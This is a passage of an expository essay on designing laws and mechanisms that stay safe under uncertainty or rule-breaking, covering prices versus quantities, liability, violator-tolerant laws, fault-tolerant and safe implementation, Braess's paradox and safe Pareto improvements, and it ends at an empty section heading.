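Suppose the government expects the marginal cost of removing waste to equal q, the number of tonnes removed, but the true cost is 2 higher or 2 lower with equal probability. The marginal benefit is 40 − 3q. Based on its estimate, the government can either order the factory to remove 10 tonnes or charge a tax of 10 on each tonne left in the water. A taxed factory removes waste until the next tonne would cost more than 10, so it removes 8 tonnes if costs are high and 12 if they are low. The best amounts, where marginal benefit equals true marginal cost, are 9.5 and 10.5. The order is therefore off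 by half a tonne and loses 0.5 in net benefit, while the tax is off by one and a half tonnes and loses 4.5. If the marginal benefit is always 10 instead, the best amounts are 8 and 12, which are what the factory removes under the tax, while the order loses 2.

Weitzman's example of a sharp bend in the benefits is the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A river whose fish die at the third dumping is a clearer case for a ban. If the factories are identical and don't care about the fish, a tax on day 3 leaves them all there if it is smaller than the saving and drives them all away if it is larger, perhaps to dump together on day 1. L1 avoids this because it bars different factories from different days. Taxes look better when many factories with unrelated costs contribute to damage that builds up gradually, since the factories that can cut their waste cheaply then cut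 the most. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each of several interacting governments can use the same comparison of slopes to choose its instrument.

Under liability, the authority doesn't have to estimate the damage in advance, because a court can measure it afterwards. In Shavell's model, each party knows how much harm h an accident would cause, but the regulator knows only how h varies across parties. A party that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), so the ideal x minimises x + p(x)h. A regulator has to set one standard for everybody, and the best one is the ideal x for a party with average h. Under liability, each party chooses its own x, but it minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is now the probability that somebody sues and y is what the party owns. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the party takes too little care.

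In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and its probability is e^(−0.1x) when a party spends x dollars on care. The most dangerous party should spend about $92. If it owns $60,000 and has a 50% chance of being sued, liability leads it to spend only about $80, which makes an accident more than three times as likely as it would be at $92. Without liability, the best uniform standard would require every party to spend $86.12.

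| Assets | Chance of being sued | Better if used alone | Best standard if combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | standard | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining the standard with liability works better than using either alone. The standard can be low because it is only needed to make the parties that pose little danger do enough, while liability makes the others do more than the standard requires. In the third case, liability is too weak to add anything.

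Regulation has a further advantage if the authority understands the danger better than the parties do. A factory that underestimates how toxic its waste is will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, also considers administrative costs, which favor liability because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors must also check factories that never cause one.

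Shavell thinks practice roughly follows this pattern. Courts deal with the neighbour whose tree falls on a garage, because the neighbour knows the tree's condition, can usually pay and is easy to identify. Governments tend to regulate pollution directly, because its source may be hard to trace, the damage can exceed what the polluter owns, and the harm is often spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing.

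## What remains safe when some agents break the rules

A fine can't stop a factory that has misread the calendar, has no money to lose or intends to kill the fish. One such factory breaking the law can be enough to kill the fish under L1, which bars each factory from one day, but not under L0, which gives each a fixed day of its own. A law's safety when some agents break it depends on how many have to do so before the harm can occur.

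### Counting violators

Suppose up to t agents may do anything while the others obey the rules, and the authority can't tell in advance which agents will disobey.

**A law prevents every prohibited outcome despite any t violators if and only if every prohibited profile contains at least t + 1 agents taking banned actions.**

If every prohibited profile contains more than t agents taking banned actions, t violators are too few to produce any of these profiles. If some prohibited profile contains at most t such agents, they can take their banned actions while the others take the lawful actions in that profile, so the harm can occur. With t = 0, the condition requires at least one banned action in every prohibited profile, which is Shi and Naumov's test for a useful law.

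| All three factories dump on | Lawbreakers under L1 | Lawbreakers under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | a | a and c |
| Day 2 | b | a and b |
| Day 3 | c | b and c |

L1 therefore tolerates no violators, while L0 tolerates one. L0 needs its seemingly excessive strictness to do this, because no law with fewer than six bans can tolerate a violator on this river. Each of the three prohibited profiles must contain two banned actions, and no action appears in more than one of them. So at most one factory may dump on each day, and if every factory must keep a lawful day, each gets a day to itself. This leaves one lawful profile, compared with eight under L1. Tolerating two violators would require banning all dumping.

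Larger groups have more room for compromise. The 30 factories from earlier share a river that can absorb 20 dumpings a day. To tolerate t violators, the law can let at most 20 − t factories dump on any one day, because t others might dump that day illegally. Tolerating each additional violator requires three more bans. The last column gives the largest number of lawful profiles that a law with that many bans can leave if every factory keeps at least one lawful day.

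| Violators tolerated | Factories allowed per day | Bans | Lawful profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 15 | 45 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 1 |

Beyond ten violators, there are no longer enough lawful places for all the factories.

Loosening a law until it is minimal can remove all of this protection, so the authority should choose t first and then drop a ban only if every prohibited profile would still contain at least t + 1 lawbreakers. It can check this by counting the lawbreakers in each prohibited profile.

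Shared actions can reduce the number of bans needed to tolerate rule-breaking, because tolerance depends on how many agents break the rules, not on how many bans there are. Suppose a bridge collapses only if two lorries cross it together. A single ban on lorries keeps the bridge safe even if any one driver ignores it.

The same method works for safe actions. An agent's lawful action stays safe despite t violators if at least t + 1 other agents take banned actions in every prohibited profile where the agent takes that action. Under L2, which bars factory a from dumping on day 1 and factory b from dumping on day 2, factory c can save the fish by dumping on day 1, but only if a obeys. Under L0, factory b's day is safe even if one other factory breaks the law.

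Tolerance also weakens one motive for obeying. With the original payoffs (1 saved by dumping on day 3, 5 lost if the fish die), factory c obeys L1 without any fine if it expects a and b to dump on day 3, because its own dumping would then kill the fish. Under L0, only a may dump on day 3. If b expects c to obey, it can dump too, saving 1 and doing no harm, and c can reason in the same way about b. If both dump, the fish die. A government that adopts L0 may therefore need fines that it would not need under L1.

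The number t is also hard to estimate because one cause can make several agents break the rules. If b and c run the same scheduling software, a single bug can make both violate the rules at once, and L0 fails. The authority needs to consider how many agents a single cause could affect, as well as how often each one misbehaves.

### Whose obedience matters

Sometimes the authority knows which agents will obey the law, not just how many might break it. Suppose it trusts factories a and b but not c. The law {a1, a3, b2} has three bans, like L1, but they all apply to a and b. It leaves a only day 2, lets b choose between days 1 and 3, and doesn't restrict c at all. Every prohibited profile contains a banned action by a or b, so if a and b obey, the fish survive whatever c does. By the count above, this law tolerates no violators, since a could kill the fish by breaking it alone. It is still a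 better choice than L1 if the authority is right to trust a and b.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge study both kinds of protection in *Robust Normative Systems* (2008). They expect some disobedience in any large system. A message about the rules may get lost, an agent may decide that the rules don't serve its interests, or a computer virus may do damage for no reason. Incentives don't work on a virus, and penalties are hard to impose across national borders.

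A group of agents is *sufficient* for a law if the law achieves its objective whenever everyone in the group obeys, whether or not anybody else does. A group is *necessary* if the law achieves its objective only if everyone in the group obeys. Under {a1, a3, b2}, factories a and b together are both sufficient and necessary. Under L0, any two factories are sufficient and no factory is necessary.

In the main example, four people at a conference share a computer room that has one printer, two scanners and three PCs. They take turns picking up or releasing equipment.

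| Person | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | printer and PC |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and PC |
| d | scanner |

The rule requires anyone who has everything they need to release it all on their next turn. The objective is for everyone to keep getting what they need. It is necessary that a and b both obey, because either could keep the only printer forever. Their obedience isn't sufficient, because c and d could each keep a scanner and b would never get one. If either c or d also obeys, one scanner stays in circulation and the objective holds.

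Ågotnes and colleagues define a law's *resilience* as the largest number of violators it can withstand, whoever they are, which is the largest t that passes the test above. In the computer room, resilience is 0, because a single violator might be a or b. If a goes home, nobody competes with b for the printer. Compliance by any two of the remaining three people is then sufficient, so resilience rises to 1. If all four people were there but each needed only a PC, resilience would be 2, because two people who never released their PCs would still leave one for the others to share.

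Some protections depend on which combinations of agents comply, rather than on how many comply or whether one fixed group does. For example, a plant might be safe from overheating as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and colleagues express such conditions as logical formulas about who complies. These formulas can describe any pattern of robustness, but in the worst case their length grows exponentially with the number of agents.

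If an objective concerns every possible course of events, such as "the fish never die", the authority can check whether a group is sufficient by working out what happens when that group obeys and everyone else does as they please. This one check is enough because further obedience only removes possibilities. For the same reason, it may not be enough when the objective is that something remains possible. As an artificial example, suppose the designer wants it to be possible that b never gets what b needs. This holds if only b obeys, since a can keep the printer, but not if a, b and c all obey. The authority may then have to check every larger group as well. In general, the problem is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample shows that a group is not sufficient, but finding one may take very long. Checking whether a group is necessary is also co-NP-complete.

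Designing a law around a group that the authority trusts to obey is harder still, because the authority has to determine whether there is a law that works whichever other agents also obey. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for Σ₂, the class of problems of the form "is there a y such that, for every x, …?"

They also expected robustness to conflict with having few bans, and found that this was only partly true. A law can depend on everybody's obedience and still contain unnecessary bans. But under a minimal law, the obedience of every agent the law restricts is necessary.

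### Mechanisms with faulty players

Economists face a similar problem with mechanisms, because the standard theory usually doesn't cover what happens when somebody doesn't play an equilibrium. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) adapted an idea from computer science, where engineers design networks that keep working when some processors fail. Eliaz also had to provide incentives, because people, unlike working processors, need a reason to follow a plan.

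In his model, up to k players are faulty and may do anything. The planner and the other players know k, but not who the faulty players are, how many there are or what they will do. In a *k-fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each player's action is best for that player whatever any k of the others do, as long as the rest follow the plan. When k = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k equals the number of other players, each player's action must be a dominant strategy.

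Good incentives don't guarantee a good outcome if an agent makes a mistake. Suppose the highest bidder in an auction wins and pays the second-highest bid. No bidder can then do better than by bidding honestly, whatever the others bid. Three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. If the third carelessly bids 12, the painting goes to the person who values it least, even though the other two bid honestly. Eliaz therefore also requires that the equilibria produce exactly the wanted outcomes, and that the result still be a wanted one after any k players depart from the plan.

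This restricts what a planner can want. Suppose three voters must choose between a, b and c, and the planner will accept any option that somebody ranks first. Voter 1 ranks a first and b second, while the others rank b first and a second, so a and b are both acceptable. If voter 1 now ranks b first, a is no longer acceptable. Only voter 1's ranking has changed, and nobody else had ranked a above b, so the planner would have to drop a based on the report of one voter, who may be faulty. Eliaz's condition, *k-monotonicity*, rules this out. If an outcome x stops being wanted when preferences change, there must be an alternative y that more than k players previously liked no better than x, and at least one of those players must now prefer y to x.

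Eliaz proves that this condition is enough, given at least three players and k < n/2 − 1, if the planner also wants any outcome that all players but one rank first. In his mechanism, all the players report everyone's preferences and propose an outcome. If at least n − k of them agree, they get what they propose. If one fewer agree, the remaining k + 1 can change the outcome, but only by uniting behind an alternative that, according to the majority's report, none of them prefers. They can't gain from this if the majority is telling the truth. (If there is more disagreement, the player who names the largest number chooses, which no honest group would want to risk.)

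The bound on k means that the theorem needs at least five players to tolerate one faulty player, so it doesn't apply to three factories. L0 can tolerate one violator among three, but it doesn't require finding out what anyone wants.

Another gap in the guarantee is that the mechanism may have other Nash equilibria, which aren't fault-tolerant and lead to unwanted outcomes. Eliaz argues that players are unlikely to settle on these, because each would have to guess what the others believe about the faulty players. This argument is plausible, but unlike a count of lawbreakers, it requires an assumption about how people think.

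### Acceptable outcomes

Requiring a wanted outcome after every mistake may be too demanding, so Gavan and Penta, in *Safe Implementation*, require only an acceptable one. The designer specifies the wanted outcomes F(θ) for each state θ of the agents' preferences, and also an *acceptability correspondence*, which assigns to each state a set A(θ) of acceptable outcomes that includes F(θ). A mechanism is safe for k deviations if, in every state, its Nash equilibria yield exactly the outcomes in F(θ), and the outcome stays in A(θ) when up to k agents deviate from an equilibrium.

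Mechanisms often rely on bad outcomes to deter agents from breaking the rules, but safety limits which of these outcomes the designer can use. Which outcomes are acceptable may also depend on the preferences the designer is trying to discover.

Gavan and Penta illustrate this with three firms, each a monopolist in its own country. A competition authority can keep the status quo (a), open the markets to competition (b), or let firm 3, which is heavily in debt, go bankrupt and have the other two share its market and debts (c). The firms know whether demand in country 3 is low, medium or high, but the authority doesn't.

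| Demand | Firms 1 and 2 | Firm 3 | Wanted | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | a, b, c | a, c, b | a | a, b |
| Medium | b, a, c | a, b, c | b | a, b |
| High | c, a, b | a, b, c | b | a, b, c |

Gavan and Penta (2023), in an earlier draft of *Safe Implementation*, explain the firms' rankings. For example, when demand is low, firms 1 and 2 don't find country 3 worth entering if they have to give up their own monopolies, but when demand is high, they would even pay firm 3's debts to get its market. The authority wants competition unless all the firms rank the status quo first, and it couldn't politically defend the bankruptcy in a state where most firms rank it last.

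If safety didn't matter, a mechanism could achieve this. With the acceptable sets in the table, no mechanism can achieve it and also stay safe when a single firm deviates. When demand is low, some equilibrium must lead to a. Suppose the firms make the same choices when demand is high. All three prefer a to b, so if a firm can only switch the outcome to b, none will, and the outcome stays a when the authority wants b. To prevent this, the mechanism has to let firm 1 or 2 switch the outcome to c, which both prefer to a when demand is high. But then a single mistake by that firm when demand is low would bankrupt firm 3, which isn't acceptable. The authority therefore has to accept the status quo when demand is high as well.

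The general condition is called *comonotonicity*. If there is one wanted outcome in each state, it has two parts. Suppose x is the wanted outcome in state θ. Suppose also that, in state θ′, nobody has come to prefer to x any outcome in A(θ) that they previously liked no better. Then:

- x must also be the wanted outcome in θ′
- everything acceptable in θ must be acceptable in θ′

The example with the firms violates the first part of the condition. Everyone ranks a above b whether demand is low or high, and c doesn't count because it isn't acceptable when demand is low. In Maskin's original theory, c does count, and the authority can want different outcomes in the two states because firms 1 and 2 rank c higher when demand is high. The second part is necessary only if the designer has made the acceptable sets as small as possible.

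Gavan and Penta prove that comonotonicity is enough for any k < n/2, given at least three agents and a condition called *safe no-veto*. Suppose that, in the current state, all agents but one agree on the best of the outcomes that are acceptable in that state or another. Safe no-veto says that the designer must then want that outcome in the current state, and that every possible outcome must be acceptable there. Roughly, no mechanism can give agents a reason to leave an outcome they already like best, so the designer has to be content with it.

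With medium demand, firms 1 and 2 agree that b is better than a. The authority wants b, but c isn't acceptable, so the condition fails. The authority can solve this by leaving c out of the mechanism. If it also accepts the status quo when demand is high, both conditions hold. Safe no-veto often holds automatically, because people who compete for the same goods rarely agree on the best way to divide them. Under mild conditions, a designer who can use lotteries doesn't need safe no-veto.

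Some economic problems satisfy these conditions easily. Suppose the designer is dividing two goods, and the agents' types can be ordered by how much of one good they would give up for more of the other. Almost any rule for dividing the goods is then safe, with outcomes as close to the wanted ones as the designer likes, because tiny changes in what people receive can provide enough incentive. Gavan and Penta also consider a single prize, such as a flat, that should go to whoever values it most. Each person most wants the flat for themselves. Failing that, they would prefer it to go to the person who values it most, and would rather nobody got it than someone less deserving. The designer can safely give the flat to the right person if giving it to nobody is always acceptable and there is always at least one other acceptable recipient.

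Other demands are impossible to meet. If each state has just one wanted outcome and no other outcome is acceptable, no single agent can change an equilibrium outcome. An equilibrium in one state is then an equilibrium in every state, so the outcome must always be the same, whatever the agents prefer.

Even a modest demand can be impossible to meet if agents may have any preferences. In the vote on which stretch of the river to close, factory a ranked the lower stretch last, b the upper and c the middle. If the government promises that no factory will get its last choice, even after a mistake, any closure would break that promise. Gavan and Penta show that this problem arises, however the agents play, whenever all strict rankings are possible and there are at least two outcomes but no more outcomes than agents.

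They also show that, if all strict rankings are possible and every outcome is wanted in some state, a mechanism can be safe only if every outcome is acceptable in every state. Suppose x is unacceptable in a state where z is wanted, but x is wanted in another state. In a third state, everyone ranks x first and z second. Comonotonicity requires x to be wanted there because everyone ranks it first. It also requires z to be wanted, because only x ranks above z, and x doesn't count since it is unacceptable in the state where z is wanted. This is a contradiction, because the designer wants only one outcome in each state.

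Gavan and Penta's approach isn't simply a relaxed version of Eliaz's, because allowing for more deviations always makes the designer's task harder under their definition but can make it easier under his. When his definition allows for more faults, an equilibrium has to survive all of them, so there are fewer bad equilibria to rule out. Gavan and Penta give an example of a rule that a designer can implement in Eliaz's sense with one faulty player but not with none.

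### What the authority has to know

Both economic approaches are built around preferences, which a law can ignore.

| | Law that tolerates t violators | Fault-tolerant mechanism | Safe mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority must know | the actions, the harmful profiles and t | which preferences are possible, what is wanted under each, and k | the same, and what is acceptable under each |
| Agents must know | the law | one another's preferences and k | one another's preferences |
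| Assumed of the other agents | they obey | they play a fault-tolerant equilibrium | they play a Nash equilibrium |
| Result after the deviations | no prohibited outcome | a wanted outcome | an acceptable outcome |

The economists' designer gets more in return, since the outcome can depend on what people want. But the deviations economists consider are milder than a breach of L0. An agent who deviates in a mechanism makes an unexpected choice from the options on offer, and the designer has already decided what follows from it. The designer can't decide what happens when a factory secretly pumps waste into the river. A safe mechanism protects the fish against this only if the designer has included secret pumping among the possible actions, along with its real effect on the river.

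## Guarantees when play cannot be predicted

A useful law keeps the fish alive whichever lawful days the factories choose, because the authority has listed the harmful profiles and checked that the law forbids all of them. An authority that wants to improve people's lives, for instance by shortening their journeys, usually can't use this method. It has to predict both what drivers would have done without the rule and what they will do under it, because the rule's effect on journeys depends on both.

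### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everybody down. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning. The northern route starts on a narrow lane and ends on a motorway, and the southern route has them in the opposite order. Each motorway always takes 25 minutes, while each lane takes T/50 minutes when T drivers use it. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and everyone arrives after 500/50 + 25 = 35 minutes.

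The council then builds a link from the end of the northern lane to the start of the southern one, which takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both lanes and avoid the motorways. A lane never takes more than 1,000/50 = 20 minutes, which is less than the 25 minutes on a motorway, so using both lanes is a dominant strategy. All drivers do so, and the journey now takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes.

Every driver uses the link, but closing it would save each of them five minutes in equilibrium. With a different amount of traffic, closing it could leave drivers worse off.

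| Drivers | Minutes without the link | Minutes with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 29 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |

The link slows everyone down when there are between about 830 and 2,500 drivers. Below that range it helps, and above it nobody uses it.

These figures also depend on drivers reaching an equilibrium. If the council closes the link and 900 of the 1,000 drivers take the northern route, their journey takes 18 + 25 = 43 minutes, which is longer than with the link open. Everyone is at least as well off after the closure only if no more than 750 drivers choose the same route.

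Now suppose the link crosses a weak bridge. Closing the link guarantees that no one will fall from the bridge into the river, however the drivers divide themselves between the two routes. The designer may only be able to forecast the same ban's effect on traffic, because that depends on how the drivers divide.

### Computing a better set of options

Oesterle and Sharon (2022), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, developed an algorithm that looks for bans that improve the result. They require the same ban for every player, both for fairness and because an authority may be unable to tell players apart. In their two-player version of Braess's paradox, each player chooses a, b or c. Action b is always a best response, and when both choose it, they get 1 each. If the authority bans b, then in each equilibrium one player chooses a and the other c,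 and both get 2. The authority could raise their total from 4 to 5 by giving the players different bans, but the same-ban requirement excludes this.

A restricted game may have several equilibria, and the authority can't choose which one the players reach. Oesterle and Sharon therefore judge a ban by its worst equilibrium, the one with the lowest total payoff. Their algorithm, SOAR, starts with no bans and finds the worst equilibrium. For each action the players use in that equilibrium, it tries banning a small interval around the action, then repeats these steps on each restricted game.

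SOAR can skip bans that leave every action in a worst equilibrium lawful. Nobody gains by deviating from an equilibrium, and banning other actions only removes possible deviations, so the bad equilibrium survives. Any ban that improves the worst case must therefore remove at least one action from each of the worst equilibria.

One test uses two firms that each decide how much to produce. Each unit costs 12 to make and sells for 120 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' quantities. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 36 × (48 − 12) = 1,296. If the authority caps each firm's production at 27, each produces 27 and earns 27 × (66 − 12) = 1,458.

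Oesterle and Sharon's analysis gives a less restrictive law, which bans only quantities between 27 and 54. Under this law, a firm whose rival produces 27 earns 1,458 by producing either 27 or 54, but choosing 54 reduces the rival's profit to 729. That unequal outcome is also an equilibrium, and the authority has to extend the ban slightly beyond 54 to exclude it.

Both firms gain from the cap, but their customers pay 66 instead of 48, so the authority has in effect organised a cartel. "Social utility" in this test is the sum of the two firms' profits, so the algorithm doesn't account for anybody who isn't a player. An authority that cares about customers has to include their welfare in the formula.

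SOAR's results matched the theory closely in both tests. In the production game, it raised the worst equilibrium's total profit by about 12.5 percent while banning about a quarter of the possible quantities. The number of equilibria it computed grew with the square of the range of quantities, much more slowly than the exponential upper bound that Oesterle and Sharon proved.

The proof that SOAR finds the best restriction assumes that every restricted game has an equilibrium and that a subroutine can find the worst one. The authority also has to know every player's payoffs. The algorithm handles only actions that lie along a line, such as quantities, and only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If the players don't reach an equilibrium, the outcome may be worse than the worst equilibrium, and Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that learning programs sometimes don't reach one.

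Giving agents more options can also help. In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), Geffner and Tennenholtz describe a game in which three pirates divide 300 coins and each can cooperate or defect. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get 100. All three cooperating is an equilibrium, but any two can gain by defecting together.

The designer can give every pirate a third action, "betray". If one of two conspirators defects and the other betrays, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. If both betray, they kill each other. Two pirates can no longer trust each other enough to conspire, and if all three cooperate, nobody uses the new action. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can protect any equilibrium this way if payoffs are bounded. But the designer has to know the original payoffs and control the payoffs of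 the new actions, which an authority that can only ban actions can't do.

### Mechanisms that rely on fewer assumptions

Economists have long worried that their mechanisms require too much knowledge. In a summer school lecture, *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks (2026) divides the classic work into three approaches. Some designers look for dominant strategies, which exist for few of the goals a designer might have. Others follow Maskin in assuming that agents know one another's preferences. Still others assume they know the probabilities that agents assign to each other's private information, and design the best mechanism for those probabilities.

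The third approach can produce strange advice. In theory, a seller who knows exactly how the bidders' valuations are correlated can almost always capture the bidders' entire gain by adding side bets to an auction. Brooks points out that nobody sees such auctions in practice. A small error about the bidders' beliefs could ruin the calculation.

The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that its analyses require. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Rules of trade may be common knowledge, but one trader's estimate of another's preferences rarely is. Wilson had written in 1985 that trading rules should be "belief-free", and Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin later looked for "detail-free" auctions that work in a broad range of circumstances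 (Bergemann and Morris, *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, 2012).

The auction from the previous section comes close to this ideal. It is called a second-price auction because the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 8, any bid above 8 wins the painting for 8, but if it is 12, the bidder can win only by paying 12. A bid of 10 wins exactly when winning is worthwhile, so bidding honestly is dominant. Neither the bidder nor the auctioneer needs to know anything about the rivals.

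This argument fails if the rivals know something that affects what the painting is worth to the bidder. Designers then often use a weaker condition called *ex post equilibrium*. Strategies form an ex post equilibrium if no agent would want to change its action after learning the others' private information, as long as the others follow their strategies. Dominant strategies always form an ex post equilibrium, so honest bidding in the second-price auction is one. But an ex post equilibrium can exist without dominant strategies.

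For example, suppose two companies have each surveyed half of an oil field. To each company, the field is worth its own estimate plus half of the other's. Each reports an estimate, and the company with the higher report wins the field and pays one and a half times the lower report. If the estimates are 10 and 8 and both companies are honest, the first pays 12 for a field worth 10 + 4 = 14. The second could win only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay 15 for a field worth 8 + 5 = 13, so neither could gain by misreporting. But if the second company's estimate is 2 and it reports 9, the first pays 13.5 for a field worth 10 + 1 = 11, so honesty is best only if the other company is honest too.

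*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) shows when a mechanism that works for all possible beliefs must also work in ex post equilibrium. The converse is easy to show, because if honesty is best whatever the others' information turns out to be, it is best whatever an agent believes about that information.

Conversely, suppose the designer wants exactly one outcome for each combination of private information. The mechanism must work for agents with any possible belief, including an agent who is certain what the others know. Such an agent can calculate the results of honesty and of each lie. Honesty must therefore be best for every combination of information that the agent could be certain of, which makes it an ex post equilibrium.

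This argument can fail if the designer would accept several outcomes, because the mechanism can then select different acceptable outcomes for agents with different beliefs. Bergemann and Morris prove that the two requirements still coincide if agents value money in the usual additive way and the designer can make any payments. The requirements can differ when the payments must balance, so that the designer neither gains nor loses money.

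A designer who uses ex post equilibrium must still know some details. The oil auction's price formula works only if the auctioneer knows that each company gives the other's estimate half the weight of its own. Like the safe mechanisms of the previous section, this approach relies on the agents reaching an equilibrium.

Some designers respond by choosing the mechanism with the best worst-case result, an idea that Hurwicz suggested in 1972. They must then decide what may vary between cases, and Brooks lists what agents know, what they want and which equilibrium they reach. He admits that economists still struggle to justify this cautious criterion, but he thinks it is a productive way to find simple mechanisms. L1 also guards against the worst case, but without assuming that the factories reach an equilibrium.

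### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes to a game that are certain to be Pareto improvements, even if nobody can predict how the agents will play the original game or the changed one. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI).

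In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can demand the desert or yield it, and it can raise an army or send only its leader. If only one country has an army, it invades and gets a payoff of 5, while the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore dominant, and the only uncertainty is who will demand the desert. If both do, they fight a devastating war.

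Suppose the parliaments agree to forbid armies. They also agree to reward their commissions as if war still broke out when both leaders demand the desert, so each commission loses 3 in that case. The table gives the countries' own payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| Choice | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
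| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions' rewards under the new instructions are the payoffs in the middle column. They face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands as before. Each country then gets at least what it would have got by default, and both gain 4 if there would have been a war. Nobody has to estimate how likely that was. (If each commission demanded the desert with probability 1/4, which is an equilibrium, the change would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.)

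The artificial rewards are essential. If the parliaments banned armies without them, demanding the desert would be dominant, because a double demand would no longer do any harm. Both countries would demand it and get 1 each. The ban would prevent war however the commissions play, but it wouldn't be an SPI, because in cases where Bobbesia would have yielded by default, Aliceland would get 1 instead of 2.

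Each parliament must also make its instructions depend on the other's, since disarming alone would invite an invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that giving instructions that refer to each other in this way can be an equilibrium between the parliaments. The proof requires each country's default payoff to be at least the payoff that the other can't prevent it from getting.

Sometimes an ordinary ban is enough. In another of their examples, player 1 can steal from a shared resource or refrain, and player 2 can control access to the resource or leave it open.

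| | Player 2 controls | Player 2 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 steals | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 refrains | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing is dominant for player 1, so player 2 controls access and the players get 1 and 2. If player 1 can't steal, player 2 does best by leaving access open, and both get 4. A law against stealing is therefore an SPI as long as player 1 obeys it and neither player chooses a dominated action. Closing Braess's link isn't an SPI under the same assumption. The closure leaves 1,000 drivers with two routes, neither of which is dominated, and if they all choose the same one, the journey takes 45 minutes instead of 40.

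### Do agents play similar games alike?

The argument for the desert agreement depends on two assumptions:

1. Agents never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
2. If two games without dominated actions have the same structure, agents play them in the same way. Games have the same structure if relabelling the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one into the other.

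These two assumptions are weaker than assuming an equilibrium, since they don't specify what agents do in any game that still offers a real choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer support them with arguments, not experiments, and both assumptions can fail.

The first fails if agents can make further commitments or expect to meet again. Defecting is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma, but two people who play it repeatedly may both gain by cooperating. Many people also cooperate in one-off laboratory versions, where defecting would earn them more money. Perhaps they care about more than money, in which case the designer has written down the wrong payoffs.

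The second assumption conflicts with what Thomas Schelling called focal points. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place may both go to its most famous station. The payoffs would be the same if they met at any other station, so their choice depends on the station's fame, which is not part of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a designer should include any context that matters in the description of the game. The assumption then applies only if the designer can carry that context over to the new game, or if no context matters.

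In the desert example, the players know more than the payoffs. A commission of generals might hesitate to start a war but risk a smaller bonus without much thought, even if the two are equally bad in the payoff table. They would then demand the desert more often under the new instructions, and a country that would have got 2 could end up with 1. The assumption is more plausible for software that sees only the payoffs.

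Rock–paper–scissors is symmetrical, so it keeps its structure if rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors becomes rock. If agents had to respect every such relabelling, anyone who played rock would also have to play paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play respects one of the possible relabellings. To show that their two assumptions are consistent, they imagine agents who remove dominated actions and then look up the remaining game in a book. The book has one page for each game structure and lists a recommended action for each player. Such agents would satisfy both assumptions, but real agents might not.

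Even with both assumptions, deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete for two players. The designer has to fit the reduced game onto some part of the original so that no payoff falls. If the players can also commit to any lottery over the original outcomes, the problem becomes easy, because they only need to find an outcome that might occur and a lottery that is better than it for at least one player and worse for none.

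### An authority that chooses between games

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a principal who decides which game other people will play, as an authority does when it chooses between laws. The principal can have any preferences over outcomes, so an improvement no longer has to benefit all the players.

They treat this as an inference problem. Each game is a variable whose value is its unknown outcome. Each assumption is a constraint on a pair of variables, such as "if Alice and Bob both swerve in this game, they both swerve in that one". One game is a *safe improvement* on another if its outcome is preferred in every case that satisfies all the constraints.

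In the example, the first game is a version of chicken with an extra, dominated action for one player. The second game leaves that action out. The third has the same structure as the second, but every payoff x becomes 2x + 4. The first assumption links the first two games and the second assumption links the last two, so together they link the first game to the third. If all the original payoffs are above −4, every player does better in the third game, so the principal should choose it and needn't know who will swerve.

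With arbitrary constraints, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A simpler method combines constraints a few at a time, as in the chicken example. This can miss valid conclusions, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it finds all of them if the constraints satisfy a condition called max-closedness. Most of the natural assumptions satisfy it, including that agents drop dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

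### Programs that renegotiate

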